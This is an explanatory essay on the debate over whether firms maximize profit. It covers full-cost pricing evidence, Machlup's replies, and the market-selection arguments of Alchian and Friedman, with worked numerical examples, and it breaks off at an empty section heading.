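# Market selection and as-if profit maximization: the Alchian and Friedman argument about firms

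## The dispute over whether firms maximize profit

The market selection argument in economics is a way to predict what firms do without knowing what their managers intend. Firms that do badly shrink or close and firms that do well grow, so the firms an economist observes have already been filtered. The American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman published the best-known versions in 1950 and 1953, respectively. They were responding to trouble with the standard theory of the firm, in which every firm maximizes profit. This means it chooses the available action that yields the most profit or, where results are uncertain, the most expected profit. Researchers had asked businessmen how they set prices, and the businessmen had described something other than maximizing profit.

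### The marginal rule

Suppose a firm is the only seller of some product in a town. Its price is 10 minus the quantity it sells, so it has to charge less to sell more. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the firm has no other costs.

| Quantity | Price | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Revenue added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
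| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 | −1 |

The best quantity is 4, which sells at a price of 6 and earns a profit of 16. Economists usually find this answer by looking at one unit at a time. Marginal cost is what one more unit adds to cost, here always 2. Marginal revenue is what one more unit adds to revenue, and it is lower than the price because the firm has to cut the price of every unit to sell the extra one. The fourth unit adds 3 to revenue and 2 to cost, so it is worth making, but the fifth adds only 1 to revenue. If the firm can sell fractions of a unit, revenue is q(10 − q), which grows at the rate 10 − 2q, and setting that rate equal to 2 gives q = 4 again. This gives the marginal rule that profit is highest where marginal revenue equals marginal cost.

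The economist Joan Robinson built a theory on this rule in 1933. According to *Full cost, profit and competition*, the theory covered perfect competition (many small sellers, none able to move the market price), monopoly, and oligopoly (few sellers). Economists who reasoned this way became known as marginalists.

To do this calculation, a manager would need a lot of information, including how much the firm would sell at prices it has never charged. But the rule gives definite predictions. If wages go up and unit cost rises from 2 to 3, the best quantity falls from 4 to 3.5 and the best price rises to 6.50, so a maximizing firm would produce less and presumably employ fewer people.

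### What businessmen told the economists

Most of this account of the dispute comes from *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997), a short history by a philosopher of economics. In 1939 two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, reported on how 38 firms set their prices. A high proportion used what Hall and Hitch called "full cost". A manager estimated the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output, including overheads such as buildings and machinery, and then added a percentage for profit. Hall and Hitch described this as a rule of thumb and said that producers used it because they cannot know their demand or marginal revenue curves.

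The procedure doesn't use information about what customers would pay at other prices. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, noted that, from the usual theoretical standpoint, such a rule could hit the profit-maximizing price only by accident. Suppose the town monopolist's manager always charges three times unit cost, out of habit. The price is 6 and the profit is 16, which happens to be the maximum, and nobody looking at the accounts could tell this manager from one who had calculated the best price. Then demand grows, so that the price is now 14 minus the quantity. The best price rises to 8, which would earn a profit of 36, but the manager still charges 6 and earns 32.

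Hall and Hitch's sample was small and, as Mongin points out, unrepresentative. Heflebower counted only thirteen of the firms in industries with many sellers. The firms also departed from the full-cost rule at extremes of demand, so demand did have some effect on prices. A few admitted that they might charge more than full cost when demand was unusually high, and a larger number admitted that they might charge less in a deep slump.

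Hall and Hitch were also ambivalent about the theory they were attacking. To explain why prices often stayed the same, they supposed that a firm with few rivals expects them to ignore a price rise, which would lose it customers, and to match a price cut, which would gain it few. Its most profitable choice is then to keep its price unchanged. But this explanation assumes a firm that maximizes profit and has a definite idea of its demand, and Mongin observes that it flatly contradicts their claim that firms know nothing about demand.

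The finding that firms set prices by adding a markup to total cost has held up better than the explanation for it. Altomonte (2015) presented survey evidence from more than 14,000 European firms. Among those that set their own prices, roughly 75% said they add a markup to total cost, and 25% said to variable or marginal cost.

The American labor economist Richard Lester made a second challenge to the marginal rule in 1946. Around 1940 a new minimum wage had raised labor costs in the South of the United States relative to the North. If Southern firms followed the marginal rule, they should have cut back. Lester found that in some of the industries concerned, employment had instead grown more in the South than in the North. This comparison can't settle much alone, since Southern industry might have been growing for other reasons. But Lester also sent companies a questionnaire about how they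 reacted to a relative rise in costs. Their most frequent answer was making production more efficient, followed by introducing labor-saving devices, increasing sales efforts, and changing the price or quality of their products. The least frequent was the textbook response of reducing output and employment.

I think the top answer is the more damaging one if "maximize" is taken literally. A firm that finds more efficient ways to produce after wages rise could often have found them before. Lester took the answer as a sign that firms had been missing profit they could have earned, and he concluded that his data cast doubt on marginalism as a whole.

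### Machlup's reply

Fritz Machlup replied to Lester, and to Hall and Hitch, in the same journal later that year. Machlup argued, in part, that questionnaires produce unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers, and that whoever writes the questions can influence the responses without noticing.

Machlup then argued that the evidence, even taken at face value, counted only against the simplest textbook model, in which a firm under perfect competition maximizes profit over a short period. Other marginalist models could accommodate it. Members of a cartel might use full-cost pricing to keep their prices in line. Elsewhere, the customary markup might help a firm judge how strongly its customers react to price. These suggestions are reasonable and may well be right for some industries. But if some version of the theory can accommodate any answer a businessman might give, the theory has to be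 tested in some other way. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953), a sympathetic reader, thought that Machlup came dangerously close to turning the theory into a tautology.

Machlup's reply is best remembered for its analogy with a driver deciding whether to overtake a truck. A theorist could write down the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the possible acceleration, and work out when it is safe to pass. An actual driver sizes up the situation and goes ahead without solving any equations. Machlup held that showing managers can't compute marginal revenue does not refute the theory of the firm, just as showing drivers can't do the mathematics does not refute the theory of overtaking.

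Two decades later, Machlup (1967) said in *Theories of the Firm* that readers had partly misunderstood the theory, which predicts how a market will respond to a change in conditions but not how a particular firm will. When fog comes down, one can likewise predict that traffic will slow and accidents will increase, but not that any particular driver will slow down, and with only a few cars on the road even the general prediction may fail. An economist can use price theory to work out how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what one named corporation will charge. On this view, the firm in the theory is a step in the reasoning from a change in conditions to a change in prices, not a description of a real company. Machlup also admitted blurring this distinction in 1946 by writing as though the theory were meant to explain the actions of real businessmen.

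This argument has some merit, but it doesn't fully answer Lester. The Southern employment figures concerned how a change in conditions affected whole industries, which is the sort of question Machlup said the theory was for. Mongin makes this objection, and Friedman noticed something similar at the time. Lester had cited evidence on employment after changes in American minimum wages and under a German employment scheme. Of the other contributors, only George Stigler discussed that evidence, while the rest mostly argued about how businessmen think.

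### How it ended, and what it left open

At a conference in 1953, Heflebower reported that profit margins rose and fell roughly with the business cycle, and that selling prices also departed from full-cost calculations in a cyclical way. Most American economists took the dispute as settled in favor of marginalism, without a decisive test. Mongin finds this surprisingly lax. In Robinson's theory, the gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price, exactly equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price goes up by one percent. For the town monopolist, the gap is 4 out of 6, or two thirds, and the elasticity at that price is 1.5, so the formula holds. Economists could have checked this formula against real industries, but Heflebower did not attempt even a rough check and was content that prices responded to demand in some way.

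Machlup called the dispute a draw. Marginalism still dominated the textbooks, while journals kept publishing research on possible replacements, mostly meant for industries with few firms and weak competition.

Economists therefore had a theory that seemed useful for predicting prices and quantities but rested on a description of managers that seemed false. They could give up the theory, insist that managers do maximize in some loose sense, or say that the description doesn't matter, as in the driver analogy. If they chose the last option, they had to explain why a false description should lead to true predictions, and the analogy doesn't provide that explanation. A driver who misjudges an overtaking maneuver finds out within seconds, but a manager who charges 6 when the best price is 8 sees a healthy profit of 32 and no sign that it could have been 36.

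Alchian and Friedman both thought the two sides had been arguing about the wrong thing. Friedman called the question of whether businessmen consult cost and revenue curves "largely irrelevant". At a later conference, Alchian called Lester's and Machlup's views "both of them irrelevant positions", a remark quoted in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008).

### Managers, firms and industries

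Much of the dispute is easier to follow if one asks whether each claim is about a manager, a firm or an industry. Claims about a manager concern her intentions, since she may want the highest possible profit, a quiet life or a fair return on cost. Claims about a firm concern its behavior, meaning its prices, output and hiring. Claims about an industry concern which firms are in it, how large each one is and what habits they follow.

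Facts about one of these don't necessarily carry over to the others. The manager who charges three times unit cost isn't trying to maximize profit, yet as long as demand doesn't change, her firm behaves as a maximizer would. Another manager may care only about profit but misjudge demand badly. An industry can also change while every firm in it stays the same. If ten shops charge 6 and ten charge 9, the average price is 7.50. If all the expensive shops close, the average drops to 6, though no shopkeeper has changed her price or her thinking.

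That last kind of change is selection, which requires three things. The first is variation among firms. The second is that the differences affect which firms survive or how fast they grow. The third is heredity, which here means whatever makes behavior persist in a firm or pass to its copies and successors.

A numerical example shows why heredity matters. Imagine 200 towns, each with a single shop facing the demand in the table above. Half of the shops charge 6 and earn 16 a year, and the other half charge 9, sell one unit and earn 7. Every 16 of profit pays for a new shop in a new town, and each new shop copies the price of the shop that paid for it. After one year about 58% of all shops charge 6, and after two years about 66%, although nobody has compared the two prices. Suppose instead that each new shop picks its price by tossing a coin. The shops charging 6 still earn more and pay for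 more new shops, but about half of the new shops charge 9, so the share charging 6 stays at about half.

Genes carry traits from one generation to the next, but it is less obvious what plays that role in firms. Alchian treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. As Levallois notes, however, he did not make clear what in a firm would carry its behavior through time.

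Alchian argued that firms survive in a market if they earn positive profits, whatever their managers intended. Friedman argued that surviving firms act as if they were maximizing their expected returns.

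## Alchian's argument that markets keep firms with positive profits

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) began as a remark to a class at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a memoir reprinted in *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), Alchian recalled telling graduate students that Lester and Machlup should both have said "Read Darwin!" His point was that an action's survival value matters, not how a businessman explains it. He thought this too obvious to publish, but a colleague, Stephen Enke, persuaded him to write it up. Friedman refereed the paper and sent an encouraging letter.

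Alchian had trained in statistics and worked at RAND, a research organization set up in 1946 to serve the US Air Force. According to Levallois, his first study there tested the formulas that aircraft makers used to predict labor costs. The predictions were off by 25% on average for a run of 1,000 airplanes. Alchian concluded that a planner can't reliably choose between two programs unless they differ by more than the prediction error. He objected to profit maximization for much the same reason.

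### Why "maximize profit" doesn't tell a manager what to do

Alchian took this objection from the economist Gerhard Tintner. A manager who can't foresee the future can't attach a single profit to each action, because each has a spread of possible profits, and the spreads overlap. Suppose a shop can keep its present range of goods, which will earn either 10 or 14 with equal chance, or switch to a new range, which will either lose 10 or earn 40. Switching is better only if the new range sells, so telling the manager to maximize profit doesn't help. At the end of the year, somebody may know which choice would have earned more. Alchian accepted that "maximum profits" has a meaning in this sense, but denied that it could guide the choice beforehand.

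The usual solution is to choose the option with the highest expected profit, the average of the possible profits weighted by their probabilities. The new range has the higher expected profit, 15 compared with 12. Alchian replied that an average leaves out how widely the possible profits vary. His description of profit maximization as "meaningless" seems too strong here, since a manager who knows the odds can follow the expected-profit rule. But she may not want to follow a rule that leads to a loss half the time, and she will rarely know the odds. Some business problems also have so many variables that nobody could solve them even with good information.

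### What the market requires instead

Alchian therefore left the manager's decision aside and asked which firms last. He answered that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability". Firms that make losses disappear, but the town monopolist who earns 32 when she could have earned 36 stays in business.

Competition makes survival harder, but actual rivals, not an ideal firm, still set the standard. Suppose three bakeries make a loaf for 5, 6 and 7, and bread sells for 6.50. The bakery with a cost of 7 will close. A method that would cut the cost to 4 makes no difference as long as nobody uses it. If a fourth bakery then opens with that method and the price falls to 5.50, the bakery with a cost of 6 starts losing money, even though its cost hasn't changed. Alchian compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if nobody tries hard.

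Alchian also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones. If 100 shops keep the old range of goods, 100 switch to the new one, and any loss closes a shop, all of the cautious shops might survive, along with about 50 of the shops that switched. But the 50 richest shops will all be ones that gambled, so an observer who studied only them would overestimate the chance that a gamble succeeds.

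### Adoption and adaptation

A firm adapts when its manager changes what it does to suit the conditions. In Alchian's terms, the environment "adopts" a firm when the conditions happen to suit what the firm already does. An outside observer may not be able to tell which of these has happened.

To isolate adoption, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where cars will still be moving later, without knowing anything about the drivers. People might call the drivers on that road foresighted, though they were only lucky. If the gasoline supplies then move to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route.

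The prediction fails if nobody took the right road. With 5,000 travelers and 20 roads there is almost no chance of this, but with 20 travelers the chance is 36%. Alchian's racetrack example has the same problem. He pointed out that if enough people bet at random, somebody will pick the winners of all eight races. But with six horses in each race, it would take about 1.7 million bettors to expect one such person, and few industries have that many firms. Chance is much less likely to produce a firm that gets many separate decisions right than one that gets a single simple choice right.

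Alchian did not think that managers act at random. They may all study the evidence carefully, but where it is weak they will come to different conclusions, and their actions together may look random.

He then applied adoption to wages, the subject of Lester's questionnaire. To put numbers on his example, suppose 100 firms make equal amounts of the same product. Half use three hours of labor and one machine-hour for each unit, and the other half use one hour of labor and three machine-hours. An hour of either costs 2, so every firm has a unit cost of 8. If the wage rises to 3, unit cost rises to 11 in the labor-heavy firms but only to 9 in the others. If the product sells for 10, the labor-heavy firms lose money and begin to close.

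Before the wage rise, the industry used one hour of labor per machine-hour. This fell to about 0.71 hours once half of the labor-heavy firms had closed, and to 0.33 once all of them had. The marginal rule predicts that firms will move in this direction, but every manager could truthfully write on a questionnaire that he had not adjusted his labor force.

This argument answers the questionnaire very effectively, and better than Machlup's reply, because it explains how the theory could predict well while managers describe something else. It is a weaker answer to Lester's other evidence. The industry in the example ends up employing fewer people unless the surviving firms expand a great deal, but Lester had found employment growing in some of the Southern industries where wages had gone up. The example also assumes that each firm keeps its mix of labor and machines long enough for losses to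 close it, which is the requirement of heredity.

### What long survival says about skill

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to explain how luck could keep some firms in business for a century and some families rich for generations. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

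The arithmetic roughly supports his claim. Two players can be level only after an even number of tosses. The probability that they are never level during the first 2n tosses is the number of ways to get n heads in 2n tosses, divided by 2^(2n). For large n, this is close to 1/√(πn).

| Time played | Tosses (2n) | Pairs still playing, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Two tosses | 2 | 500,000 |
| One day | 28,800 | about 4,700 |
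| Ten years | about 105 million | about 78 |
| A thousand years | about 10.5 billion | about 8 |

Most pairs stop almost at once, but the rest drop out more and more slowly, because a player still ahead after a long time is usually far ahead. After the first toss, a million winners are each one toss ahead, for a total lead of a million tosses. Because the coin is fair, this total stays the same on average, and after ten years about 78 pairs account for all of it. Chance alone has therefore given the leading players in these pairs an average lead of nearly 13,000 tosses.

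Alchian concluded that we can't infer anything about a firm's skill from its having lasted a hundred years until we know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. He suggested that there might be fewer old firms than we would expect from luck alone.

His conclusion needs qualifying, because survival is evidence of skill and the evidence gets stronger with time. Suppose another 1,000 pairs join the game, each with one player good enough to win 51% of the tosses. About 2% of these pairs never draw level, so about 20 are still playing after ten years and still about 20 after a thousand. The 78 lucky pairs far outnumber them at ten years, but only 8 lucky pairs are left at a thousand. Whether survival is strong enough evidence to conclude that a pair has a skilled player depends on how rare skill was at the start.

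In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use Alchian's paper to suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may help them. They say that the persistence of these features "argues strongly" for this. By Alchian's reasoning, persistence is weak support unless one also knows what else firms tried and how often it failed.

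Borel's game is not a good model of an industry in other respects. Both members of a pair keep playing, even the one who is 13,000 tosses behind, but a firm that far behind would have closed long before.

### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian first showed how much selection could do without purposeful behavior, then added such behavior to his account. His managers try to make profits, though not maximum profits, and they copy successful firms because they can't calculate the best action. Alchian explained customary markups and standard advertising policies as "codified imitations of observed success". This explanation gives a sensible origin for the full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch had found, even if businessmen's own justifications for it were poor.

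A custom also spares managers decisions that others might blame them for. But when conditions change, success may depend on dropping the custom at the right moment. Whether people who drop it are later called innovators or reckless depends on whether they succeed. Some innovation is accidental. A firm that copies a rival badly may pick up a feature that turns out to help, and other firms may then copy that feature.

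Alchian did not think full-cost pricing was a rule a firm could simply follow. A manager can set a price that would cover all her costs at normal sales, but whether it covers them depends on how much customers buy. He compared trying to follow the rule to trying to control a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle by hand.

Managers can also experiment. Economists had often assumed that trial and error would lead a firm to the most profitable position, so that it would end up where a perfect calculator would have started. Alchian said that this requires at least two conditions:

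- The manager must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which means comparing its result with what other actions would have brought.
- Profit must keep rising all the way to the best position, with no dip in between.

The town monopolist in the earlier table meets both conditions as long as demand stays the same. If she starts at a price of 9 and cuts it by 1 each year, her profit rises from 7 to 12, 15 and then 16. The next cut lowers it to 15, so she returns to 6, the most profitable price.

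Suppose demand grows in the year of that last cut, so the price is now 14 minus the quantity. At a price of 5 she sells 9 units and earns 27. Her profit has risen from 16 to 27, so she will naturally think the cut worked. But her accounts don't show that she would have earned more by leaving the price at 6, and more still by raising it to 8.

Alchian illustrated the condition about dips with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may have to climb down first or hop to another rock. Similarly, a workshop that would do better with machines may have some bad years first while it pays for them and retrains its workers. If it judges each step by whether profit went up, it will never buy the machines.

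Alchian said he could not settle whether economic life meets these conditions, though he thought the evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable". In a changing environment, a firm learns little from its trials except whether it is still in business. Methods that work may emerge in the economic system because many firms try different things and some survive, but an individual firm can't count on finding such methods by searching.

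### Where Alchian stopped

Alchian refused to conclude from this that selection leaves only firms that maximize profit. He wrote that his argument carried "no implications of 'profit maximization'" and that "this difference is important". He knew of the reply that positive profit and maximum profit are the same under perfect competition, but rejected it because he thought it rested on a very implausible assumption.

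His reason was that selection can only act on methods that firms have tried. How common a method becomes depends on both how likely firms are to try it and how likely they are to survive using it. Suppose that of 1,000 new firms, one uses an excellent method that gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and 500 use a mediocre method that gives them a 30% chance. About 150 firms with the mediocre method will survive, and at most one with the excellent method. Growth and imitation could change this later, but only if conditions favor the excellent method for long enough.

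Alchian accepted that survival may push an industry toward the optimum. Economists can then predict the direction of a change, as in the wage example, without claiming that firms will reach the optimum. But he said economists should have less confidence in this prediction if firms were far from the optimum before a tax or minimum wage was introduced.

Many readers have nevertheless credited him with the stronger claim. Kay (1995) argues in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'* that Alchian carefully rejected the thesis named after him, and that the mistake spread because economists accepted Friedman's interpretation without checking it. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib in 2021, says the economist Mark Blaug introduced the term "Alchian thesis" in 1980. Levallois, by contrast, thinks Alchian did argue in the 1950 paper that industries end up with only maximizing firms.

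The text supports Kay. In its last pages, Alchian noted that readers could, if they preferred, treat the argument as an explanation of why the standard model predicts well, but added that he had already pointed out the dangers of doing so. Alchian was less careful in his memoir, first published in 1996, which describes competition as evolving toward the fittest firms, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers".

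### Enke's stronger claim and Penrose's objection

Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish, went further in 1951. He argued that if firms are in active competition, natural selection will tend in the long run to leave only those that have come close to their best possible position, through skill or luck. Economists can then predict industry totals "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

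The bakery example shows why intense competition might have this effect. If the bakery with a cost of 4 keeps expanding, or others copy its method, the price may fall until it barely covers 4 and a normal return on capital. Every bakery with higher costs then makes a loss. Positive profit now requires the best method in use, so a firm that is only fairly good can no longer survive.

Enke limited the claim to competing firms, excluding isolated monopolies, so the town monopolist can keep charging the wrong price. Even among competing firms, one must have found the best method because, as Blume and Easley point out, selection can't favor a profit maximizer if there isn't one. If no bakery has found the method that costs 4, competition will drive the price down toward 5 but no lower. Conditions must also stay the same long enough for the weaker firms to run out of money. Alchian doubted that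 they do, while Friedman later drew a conclusion closer to Enke's.

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University who had studied under Machlup, criticized the argument on different grounds in 1952. Levallois recounts her objection in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* Penrose accepted that analogies can make a dull explanation more vivid, but she thought that firms and organisms had too little in common for the analogy to explain anything. Firms, she argued, grow because people deliberately look for profit. Treating innovation as a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, when people's aims could explain it. She also worried that talk of natural selection makes the growth of large companies seem natural, even inevitable, and draws attention away from questions of ethics and public policy.

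Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said an earlier draft of his 1950 paper had contained no biology, and that he had added the analogy because readers thought it would help. Penrose answered by quoting the paper, where Alchian wrote that his approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection".

Penrose was right about the wording, but the argument doesn't need biology, as Alchian said. The travelers, the coin tossers and the wage example all work without it. Levallois argues that the logic owes more to statistical mechanics, in which a gas has a steady pressure although its molecules move erratically. Alchian made this comparison himself when he remarked that atoms do not know the laws of nature.

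Penrose's point about deliberate action still applies if the analogy is dropped. Alchian did not deny that managers have purposes, and he gave imitation and conscious innovation a large role. But in his account the outcome depends on which actions firms try, and that depends partly on what managers want and believe. An economist who knows only the conditions for survival can rank the methods already in use, but to predict which new methods will appear, she also has to know something about the people who might invent them.

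## Friedman's argument that surviving firms act as if they maximize returns

Friedman made his selection argument in about a paragraph of a long essay on how economists should test their theories. He led up to it with examples about leaves and billiards, and called the move from these to firms "only a short step".

### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman began with how densely leaves grow on different parts of a tree. He proposed that leaves are positioned as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, given where its neighbors are, and as if it knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. The hypothesis predicts that leaves will be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, on a northern slope or where something shades the south side. The hypothesis is only about the density of leaves, so it doesn't require them to deliberate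 or move. Friedman thought it plausible because leaves grow better where there is more sun.

Friedman had used the billiard example before, in a 1948 paper with Leonard Savage. The hypothesis is that an expert player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths, judged every angle accurately by eye and did the calculations in an instant. Friedman did not believe that any player does this. He was confident in the hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow get much the same result would not be an expert.

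Friedman proposed that firms behave under a wide range of circumstances as if they were rationally seeking to maximize their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. He thought that what people say about how they make decisions is not a relevant test of such a hypothesis. A businessman may say that he prices at average cost, much as Hall and Hitch's businessmen did. A billiard player may say that he just figures out where to hit the ball, and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman compared questionnaires about business decisions to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

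The part about information makes this claim demanding. The town monopolist who still charges 6 after demand has grown may be doing her best with what she knows, but a firm that knew its demand would charge 8.

Friedman's claim is also loose about what firms maximize. He accepted Tintner's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance, and he used "expected returns" to cover either expected money or expected utility, which weights each outcome by how much it matters to the person choosing. A shop that turns down an even chance of losing 10 or earning 40 can therefore count as a maximizer if its owner minds losses enough, and so can a shop that accepts. Selection works through the money a shop actually earns, regardless of how its owner feels about risk, so it can't support a claim this broad.

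### The argument in steps

Friedman allowed that a firm's behavior might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If it happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, the firm prospers and gains resources for expansion. If it doesn't, the firm tends to lose resources, and only resources from outside can keep it going. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Firms behave differently, for whatever reason.
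2. A firm that behaves roughly as a maximizer would gains resources and expands.
3. A firm that behaves otherwise tends to lose resources.
4. Outsiders can keep such a firm going, but their support is limited.
5. The process has had enough time to work.
6. Therefore, surviving firms behave approximately as maximizers would.

Friedman stated the second and third steps almost in these words. He mentioned outside resources without saying that they are limited, and he only hinted at the time required.

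The third step is the weakest, because a firm can fall short of the maximum without making a loss. The monopolist who earns 32 instead of 36 still gains resources. The step holds if competition is strong enough that any firm well below the maximum loses money, which is why Enke restricted his version to competing firms. Friedman stated the argument without this restriction.

One could repair the step by saying that weaker firms grow more slowly, even if they don't lose money. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms earning 16% a year, the highest possible return, and the other half to firms earning 7%. All of them reinvest everything, and their rates of return don't change as they grow. The ratio of the better firms' capital to the weaker firms' capital rises by a factor of 1.16/1.07 each year, and after 27 years the better firms own 90% of the capital. If the weaker firms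 earn 14%, this takes 126 years. Firms that make large mistakes therefore lose share much faster than firms that make small ones, so how closely the survivors approximate maximizers depends on how long conditions stay the same.

The argument also depends on premises that Friedman did not state, including that firms keep behaving the same way over time. He described what happens "whenever" a firm's behavior is close to maximizing returns, but a firm may behave that way one year and not the next. Selection then cannot make such behavior more common, as with the new shops that picked their prices by tossing a coin. The economist Sidney Winter later based his critique on this gap.

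Friedman's argument also assumes, without saying so, that some firm is already close to the maximum, since selection can only favor firms that exist. Friedman's maximizer gets every decision right, including price, hiring and advertising. A firm is about as unlikely to do this by chance as a bettor at Alchian's racetrack is to pick every winner, though chance might produce firms that get most of the important decisions roughly right.

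### Growth, practice and removal

The processes in Friedman's examples differ greatly, though their results are similar. A tree has more leaves on its sunny side because leaves grow better there, and no leaf passes a trait on to other leaves. Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, compares this to wheat growing better in rich soil than among stones, which people understood long before Darwin. In a Darwinian explanation, the kinds of tree that happened to arrange their leaves well would have left more descendants with the same arrangement. The biologist David Sloan Wilson draws a related distinction in *A Tale of Two Classics* between why sunflowers turn toward the sun, which selection explains, and how each sunflower does it, which the plant's physiology explains.

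The closest economic parallel to Friedman's leaves is probably the location of shops. Shops may be most common where there are most customers, even if no shopkeeper has compared neighborhoods, because shops in empty streets fail. But this claim about an industry doesn't imply that any of the shops charges the most profitable price, and Friedman's conclusion was about the behavior of individual firms.

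The billiard player, by contrast, became good through practice. He wants to win, and he sees the result of each shot within seconds. Tournaments may remove weak players, but removing them doesn't improve anyone's aim. The example is also persuasive partly because Friedman calls the player an "expert". A player who kept missing would by definition not be an expert, whereas a firm that keeps charging the wrong price may still be in business.

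To show what a properly Darwinian version would look like, Lagueux invented "labyrinth billiards". The table is a maze so complicated that even the best players can't predict where a ball will go. Each player chooses a first shot at random and then repeats it, and those who pocket too few balls are eliminated. Eventually, the remaining players make roughly the shots given by the inventor's formula, though none of them can aim. If the maze changes slowly, the players can keep up as long as somebody occasionally changes shot by accident.

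Friedman's argument needs a mechanism like this one, because he allowed firms' behavior to come from random chance. Managers might instead learn as billiard players do, and could then approach the maximum without any firm closing. But in that case, how managers make decisions and how clearly they can see the results matter a great deal. The monopolist, for example, never learned from her accounts that she should charge 8.

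Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, argues that a rough theory of selection connects all of these examples, since selection can produce the same result as the best rational choice. This theory fits labyrinth billiards better than ordinary billiards, where players become skilled mostly through practice.

Lagueux goes too far when he concludes that economists must choose between explaining a result by natural selection and explaining it by rational managers. Suppose ten of a hundred players work out a good shot and the other ninety are eliminated. The ten players' reasoning explains where the shot came from, and elimination explains why everyone still playing uses it.

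### Predictions and assumptions

The essay is better known for a different claim, that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Friedman illustrated this with the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, t is the time, and g is about 32 feet per second per second. By this formula, a ball dropped from 64 feet lands after two seconds. The formula is exact only in a vacuum, and air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. One can find out whether that is close enough to zero only by dropping things. The formula works well for a compact ball and badly for a feather.

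This claim and the selection argument are independent. If good predictions are the only test, economists can use the maximization hypothesis wherever it predicts well, without knowing why it does. Someone could also accept that markets remove firms that are far from the maximum and still think economists should care whether their assumptions are true.

Unlike a list of past successes, the selection argument gives a reason to expect the hypothesis to work in cases nobody has tried. It also suggests where the hypothesis will fail, such as among subsidized firms or isolated monopolies. But an economist who uses the argument this way has to believe that behavior persists and that firms far from the maximum shrink. If these premises are false, the argument gives no reason for confidence, so Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions doesn't apply to them.

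### The record of successful applications

Friedman thought selection was less important evidence for the hypothesis than its "countless applications" to particular problems, in which its implications had repeatedly failed to be contradicted. He admitted that this evidence was extremely hard to document because it was scattered through memorandums, articles and monographs, most of which were not written to test the hypothesis. He added that economists had kept using the hypothesis for a long time and that no coherent alternative had been widely accepted.

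This is weak support as it stands, because someone who uses a theory to solve a practical problem has little reason to look for its failures. Long use is good evidence only if economists discard theories that fail, and Friedman wrote earlier in the same essay that economics is slow to weed out unsuccessful hypotheses, which are "always cropping up again". He also knew of at least one apparent contradiction, Lester's employment evidence, which most other contributors to that debate had ignored.

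His discussion of the cigarette industry has a similar problem. Friedman predicted that treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors would correctly show how a higher cigarette tax affects retail prices. He then said that the same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when the government capped cigarette prices while costs must have been rising. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the manufacturers made substantially more. Friedman's explanation was that each firm wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, and that the excess-profits tax passed much of the cost of doing so to the government.

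That may well be right. A firm that gives up some profit now to keep its customers could be maximizing its returns over a longer period. But if economists can choose the type of competition and the length of the period after they have seen the result, very little will ever contradict the hypothesis. Friedman said that people would doubtless have recognized this exception in advance, but he gave no evidence that they had.

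A correct prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if it follows from rival theories too. Friedman made this point about a tax that raises a price by exactly the amount of the tax. A competitive industry with a horizontal supply curve would produce this result, but so would a monopoly with constant marginal cost and a demand curve of the right shape.

The same difficulty arises with rules that don't maximize anything. Suppose three managers each face the town monopolist's original demand, where the price is 10 minus the quantity, and each unit costs 2. One maximizes profit, another always adds 4 to unit cost, and the third always triples unit cost. They all charge 6. If the government imposes a tax of 1 on each unit, the maximizer raises the price to 6.50, the manager who adds 4 raises it to 7, and the manager who triples unit cost raises it to 9. Evidence that prices rose after a tax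 would fit all three rules, so an economist would have to measure how much they rose to support maximization in particular. Friedman complained, with some justice, that critics of the standard theory rarely compared its predictions with those of an alternative, but he didn't make that comparison for the countless applications either.

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, argued in 1962 that the main conclusions of price theory follow even if people act at random or keep repeating whatever they did first. According to Lagueux, most commentators doubted that Becker could derive anything very significant this way. But to the extent that Becker was right, the success of those conclusions is not evidence that anybody behaves as a maximizer would.

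### What "as if" means

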